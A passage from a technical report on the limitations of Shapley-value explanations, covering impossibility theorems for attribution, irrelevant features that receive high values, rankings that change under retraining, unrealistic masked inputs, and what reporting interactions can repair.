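Many users want to know what would happen if a feature's value changed a little. A loan applicant may ask whether a slightly higher credit score would help. Shapley values don't answer this in general, because they are computed from model outputs where each feature has either its actual value or a background value.

A feature's exact Shapley value does not determine how the model's output would respond to a small change in that feature. Suppose two models each have a single feature, x, with a value of 5 and a baseline of 0. Model A outputs x/5. Model B's output rises steadily from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 4, then falls by 1 for each further unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 5, so the feature's Shapley value is 1 in both. Raising x to 5.5 increases A's output to 1.1 but reduces B's to 0.5.

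*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises this example. Its theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It assumes that some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions. Moderately large neural networks meet the second condition.

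For any attribution and any behaviour near the input x, there is a model that has both. The model can depend on a single feature, whose attribution must then equal f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function far from x can set that average to any number while leaving the function near x unchanged.

Suppose a user tries to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, from the attributions alone. Some rising model and some falling model have the same attribution, so any rule that answers "falling" with probability h for one must do so for the other. The rule is right with probability 1 − h about the rising model and h about the falling one. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip.

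Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks:

- Local sensitivity: deciding whether the output changes when a feature changes very slightly.
- Recourse: deciding whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output.
- Spurious features: deciding whether the output depends on a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

The gradient, which measures the output's slope at the input, solves the first task for small enough changes, so the task itself isn't impossible.

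The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more informative for trained networks than for the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and moved features by up to 10% of their range. For recourse and spurious features, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images. The image results also include some estimation error, because SHAP had to mask blocks of pixels to approximate the values.

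They propose defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To test for a spurious feature, a user tries random nearby values and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and the user wants to detect an output change of 0.01 as the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five queries have about a 92% chance of detecting it. For ten features that can all move at once, the number of queries rises to roughly 20,000. The direct test therefore needs far fewer queries than estimating Shapley values when the question concerns one feature, but not when it concerns many.

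The theorem doesn't apply directly to words that are either kept or masked, because there are no values in between, but replacing a word raises a similar problem. In the earlier trolley prompt, SHAP attributed most of GPT-4o mini's error to "trolley", yet replacing the word with "tram" made little difference. A Shapley value measures the effect of masking a word, which may be very different from the effect of replacing it with a synonym.

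### Irrelevant features with large values

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have published examples in which exact Shapley values appear to rank features wrongly. They judge the rankings by a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

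Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two binary features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. If absent features are averaged over both their values, then f(∅) = 0.75, f({1}) = 1, f({2}) = 1.25 and f({1,2}) = 1. The Shapley values are:

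φ_1 = [(1 − 0.75) + (1 − 1.25)]/2 = 0

φ_2 = [(1.25 − 0.75) + (1 − 1)]/2 = 0.25

The irrelevant feature receives all of the attribution and the relevant one receives none. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model with the same problem, where the relevant feature has a value of 0 and the irrelevant one has 0.5, so sharp jumps in the output aren't the cause.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any number of features from four up, there are yes-or-no models in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. The proof does not show how often training produces such models.

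The examples are consistent with the Shapley axioms. Feature 2 isn't a dummy, because it raises the average output from 0.75 to 1.25 when feature 1 is absent. Shapley values give that case as much weight as the case where feature 1 is present, whereas the logical standard doesn't count it. Still, the examples show that a Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that a feature had no influence.

In the main published reply, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva attribute the problem entirely to the value function, not to Shapley's formula. They set f(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the example, f({1}) and f({1,2}) are then 1 and the rest are 0, so the Shapley values of features 1 and 2 are 1 and 0. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) likewise treats the choice of value function as more important than the rule for dividing the total.

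Changing the value function does not always help. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) left fixed baselines to later work, but they are easy to check on the two-feature example. With a baseline of (0, 0), feature 1 gets a value of 0.5 and feature 2 gets 1, so feature 2 still ranks first even though it is irrelevant.

The logical value function ignores the size of the output, and checking whether a set is sufficient can be very hard for a complex model. Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, can avoid this difficulty by checking only a sample of inputs. But with continuous features, there could easily be no other input in the sample that shares the kept values, and the program then counts the set as sufficient. For a long film review, hardly any set of words would guarantee the classification whatever the other words were, so the value function would be 0 for nearly every coalition.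 The Shapley values would then probably be little help in identifying which words mattered.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features ranked by nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation, but the average scores ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on the iris dataset, so agreement was good on some of the simplest problems. The comparison can't show which program serves users better when they disagree, because the two measure different things.

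### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

People also use Shapley values to rank features by overall importance, often by averaging each feature's absolute Shapley values over many inputs. Correlated features make these rankings unreliable. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, while another produces a model that relies mostly on the second.

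Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of features can't have all of these properties:

- Faithful: it agrees with the order of the attributions in each model.
- Stable: it is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: it ranks every pair of features. (Completeness in the rest of this report refers to the sum of the values.)

The proof assumes that two retrained models order some pair of features differently. A complete ranking has to place one of these features above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it uses the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

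The theorem doesn't show how often retraining changes the order, so they also surveyed 77 public datasets. On each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models (boosted tree ensembles) with different random seeds and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value. They then examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one such pair appeared in its less common order in at least three of the 20 models.

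The 68% includes any dataset with at least one unstable pair, even if both features are unimportant, so it doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are useless. Datasets with more features also have more pairs, and the share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. In a separate test on Lending Club loans, correlated features never swapped ranks, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. On breast-cancer data, however, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 were in the less common order in 24 of 50 models.

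Explanations of single decisions can also change from one model to another. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the top reason for denial depended on the model.

Each ranking can be exactly right about its own model, so the instability is not an error in the Shapley values. Someone auditing a deployed model needs the values of that model. But the instability matters to a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease, since another training run might rank them differently.

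For that purpose, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. On a German credit dataset, this reduced the disagreement rate for one pair of features from 40% to zero. The average describes what such models tend to learn, so it may not describe the model in use. Training 25 models is easy for small tables but impractical for a large language model. The survey covered only tree ensembles, so it doesn't show how stable Shapley values are across versions of a language model.

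### Masked inputs unlike the training data

Shapley values depend on the model's outputs for inputs that may never occur in practice. Training does little to make those outputs sensible, yet they can determine most of a feature's Shapley value.

Suppose that two binary features are always equal in the data, with half the rows (0, 0) and half (1, 1). Two models both output 0 for the first kind of row and 1 for the second, so no test on real data can tell them apart. On the mixed inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), one model outputs 0 both times, while the other happens to output 10 and 0. With background averaging, the Shapley values for the input (1, 1) are:

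| Model | f(∅) | f({1}) | f({2}) | f({1,2}) | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0 and 0 on mixed inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outputs 10 and 0 on mixed inputs | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.75 | −2.25 |

The second model's values are exact, but they mostly reflect an input that never occurs. Conditional averaging would give 0.25 to each feature in both models, because it never mixes values that don't occur together. But as described earlier, it can give a nonzero value to a feature that a model doesn't use.

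Text has the same problem. A review with half its words masked is unlike normal writing, and a language model's output on it may depend more on how the model handles damaged text than on what the review says. The Shapley formula gives each coalition size the same total weight, so in a 100-word text, 90% of the weight in a word's value falls on comparisons where more than ten words are missing before that word is added.

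A surrogate with an R² of 0.95 on random masks predicts the model's outputs on damaged text very well, but those outputs may have nothing to do with normal use. A better check is to edit the text so that it still reads naturally and see whether the output changes as the explanation suggests. Using whole sentences or paragraphs as features also helps, because the text left after masking is still readable.

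### What reporting interactions repairs

Reporting interactions can restore the information about f that Shapley values lose. Three Möbius coefficients completely describe the three-feature game, so listing them gives a simple explanation that matches every masked output. This doesn't contradict the Impossible Trinity theorem, because a function with three coefficients can count as simple. When a model has too many important interactions to list, simplicity and accuracy conflict again.

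Interactions also help with Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature example, where the Möbius coefficients are 0.25 for feature 1, 0.5 for feature 2 and −0.5 for the pair. The last two cancel, so feature 2 adds nothing once feature 1 is present. The Shapley values, 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2, don't show this. But the cancellation doesn't prove that feature 1 guarantees the output, because f({1}) is only an average over feature 2's values. If feature 2 had three equally likely values that led to outputs of 0, 1 and 2, f({1}) would still be 1.

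Adding interaction terms doesn't show how a model responds to small changes in a feature. Models A and B above have the same f(∅) and f({1}), so every explanation based on masking is identical for both, even with interactions included. To tell them apart, a user has to query them at other values of the feature.

Interactions don't help with unrealistic inputs either, and they can make the problem more visible. In the model that outputs 10 on one mixed input, the Möbius coefficient is 5 for feature 1 and −4.5 for the pair. Both values come almost entirely from that input, but a reader might mistake them for an important discovery about the model.

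Retraining can change interactions too. If two columns carry the same information, one model may use only the first and another only the second. Neither model then has an interaction between them, so a list of interactions wouldn't show that the columns are interchangeable. Detecting this requires checking the correlations in the data or comparing several trained models.

Finally, a complete list of interactions may be too long to read. ProxySPEX keeps about 200 coefficients for a film review. A computer can quickly use them to find the words whose removal would change the surrogate's output most, but a person reading the list probably couldn't.
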